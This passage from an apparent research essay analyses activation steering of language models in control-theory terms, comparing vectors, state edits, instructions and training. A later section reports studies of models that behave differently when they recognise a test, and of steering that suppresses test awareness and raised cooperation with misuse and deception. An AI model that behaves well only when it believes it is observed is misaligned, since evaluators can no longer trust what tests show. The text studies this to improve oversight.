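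Ordinary steering vectors, by contrast, can produce the right behaviour without setting the value from which the model would normally compute it. On the first puzzle, a vector built from the model's attention heads produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, but at most about 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that stored the state. In the two language tasks where the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in activation, copying in the natural activation at that one layer had almost no effect.

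If models have mechanisms that react to abnormal activations, a small edit that later layers use in the normal way should be less likely to trigger them than a vector 77 times the natural size. That is a reason to look for such edits, but nobody has tested whether models resist them less.

Editing a state leaves the reference unchanged. In the toy loop with a reference of 0, setting the stored correction to 1 once makes y jump to 1 and then fall to 0.5, 0.25 and eventually 0, because the loop still has its old target. Setting the reference to 1 brings y to 1 and keeps it there. Similarly, changing the number that a model has stored for its progress on a task would not change its goal. In the puzzle, an edited value persists because the task has no target to which the state should return, and each new state is simply the move applied to the current one.

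To show that an edit had changed a reference, an experimenter would need a task with a target. For example, a model could be told to keep 20 crates in a simulated warehouse while random deliveries and customer orders change the number. The experimenter would find where the model represents the target of 20 and change it to 30 in the activations, leaving the written instruction unchanged. If the edit had changed the reference, the model would order crates until it had 30, and would return to 30 after further deliveries and customer orders. If the edit had changed only the model's count of the crates, the model would order too few once, then correct itself at the next accurate count.

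State edits are also difficult to prepare. Shih and colleagues knew the state's values and where to find them because they had trained the models to write the state down. Nobody knows whether honesty or awareness of being tested is stored in a similarly compact form.

### Instructions and training

A written instruction is the most natural candidate for changing a reference. It is easy to add and often works as well as steering. But in the honesty experiments, activation steering overrode a system prompt that told the model to deflect. Anyone who can write to the prompt can also change the reference, so it matters that instructions come through authorised channels. Instructions are also poorly suited to suppressing awareness of testing, because telling a model that it is not being tested may well increase that awareness.

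An operator can also combine an instruction with a steering vector. If the instruction moves the reference to 1 while the vector pushes the quantity to 1, the loop has no error to correct. The vector takes effect immediately, and the instruction keeps the loop from removing that effect. One could test this by steering a model towards honesty under three prompts: one that asks for honesty, one that asks for deception and one that asks for neither. The vector's extra effect should shrink over a long answer only if the model has a loop, and then mainly under the prompt that asks for deception.

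Training can change the dispositions that might serve as references, so its effects should outlast those of a vector added from outside. Preventative steering uses training to leave a lasting correction in the weights. But further training can reverse such changes, as when it restored much of the refusal that Glass and colleagues had edited out. Training also needs data and far more compute than adding a vector, and its result is harder to adjust afterwards.

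### Suppressing awareness of testing

Developers already rely on activation steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested the method on a model whose behaviour in deployment they knew, because they had trained it to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model write code during evaluation as it would in deployment. Hua et al. had computed the vector from the model before this training, and it still worked afterwards.

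With a commercial model, developers don't know the right answer in advance. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*), reports an experiment that suppressed the model's representations of being tested. This modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects on the other evaluations. Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises that model's system card, reports that the model again cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported a larger rise in deception than in earlier models.

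The behaviour did change, so these models did not cancel the steering completely. The effects may be small because the model behaves much the same whether or not it recognises a test, as developers hope, or because the steering failed to remove the awareness. Mowshowitz notes that in Opus 4.6 the steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on unspoken awareness. A network that restored its representation of being tested would produce this pattern, but so would a steering vector that acted mainly on what the model says.

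Even the increase in misuse is ambiguous. Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing this would make it worse at spotting harmful requests, and the increase would not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal representations also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Developers who steer against test awareness should therefore also measure whether the representation stays suppressed in later layers and at later tokens, because unchanged behaviour is reassuring only if it does.

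The table compares the interventions. Its predictions assume an ideal integral loop that regulates the quantity in question. No experiment has found such a loop in a language model.

| Intervention | Entry point | Predicted persistence | Evidence in models | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | Regulated quantity | None, unless the push exceeds the loop's limit | Honesty lasted five turns against contrary instructions | Lower general ability, repetition |
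| Vectors at several layers | Regulated quantity, at several depths | Better against later layers, none against a loop across tokens | Saadatinia and colleagues found steering more dependable, but did not measure compensation | Autoencoders at several layers |
| PID steering | Regulated quantity, with errors measured in advance | Same as a constant vector | Nguyen and colleagues found small gains over proportional methods | Example prompts, tuning of three gains |
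| Linear-quadratic control | Regulated quantity, measured live | Better against partial compensation, none against an integrator | Skifstad and colleagues found the largest drop in toxicity | Calculating the gains, some loss of fluency or knowledge |
| Projection | Regulated quantity, set at one layer | Withstands opposition below that layer, not above it | Honesty rose in a game of deception and after harmful fine-tuning | Can alter ordinary text |
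| Edit of a stored state | Value used in later steps | Lasts only if no target opposes it | Shih and colleagues found that models computed from the new value in 80% and 91% of cases | Finding where the model stores the value |
| Instruction | Probably the reference | Lasts while the model follows it | Often rivals steering, but steering can override it | Anyone with access to the prompt can change it |
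| Weight training | Dispositions, possibly references | Lasts until further training opposes it | Fine-tuning undid much of an edit to refusal | Data, compute, harder to adjust |
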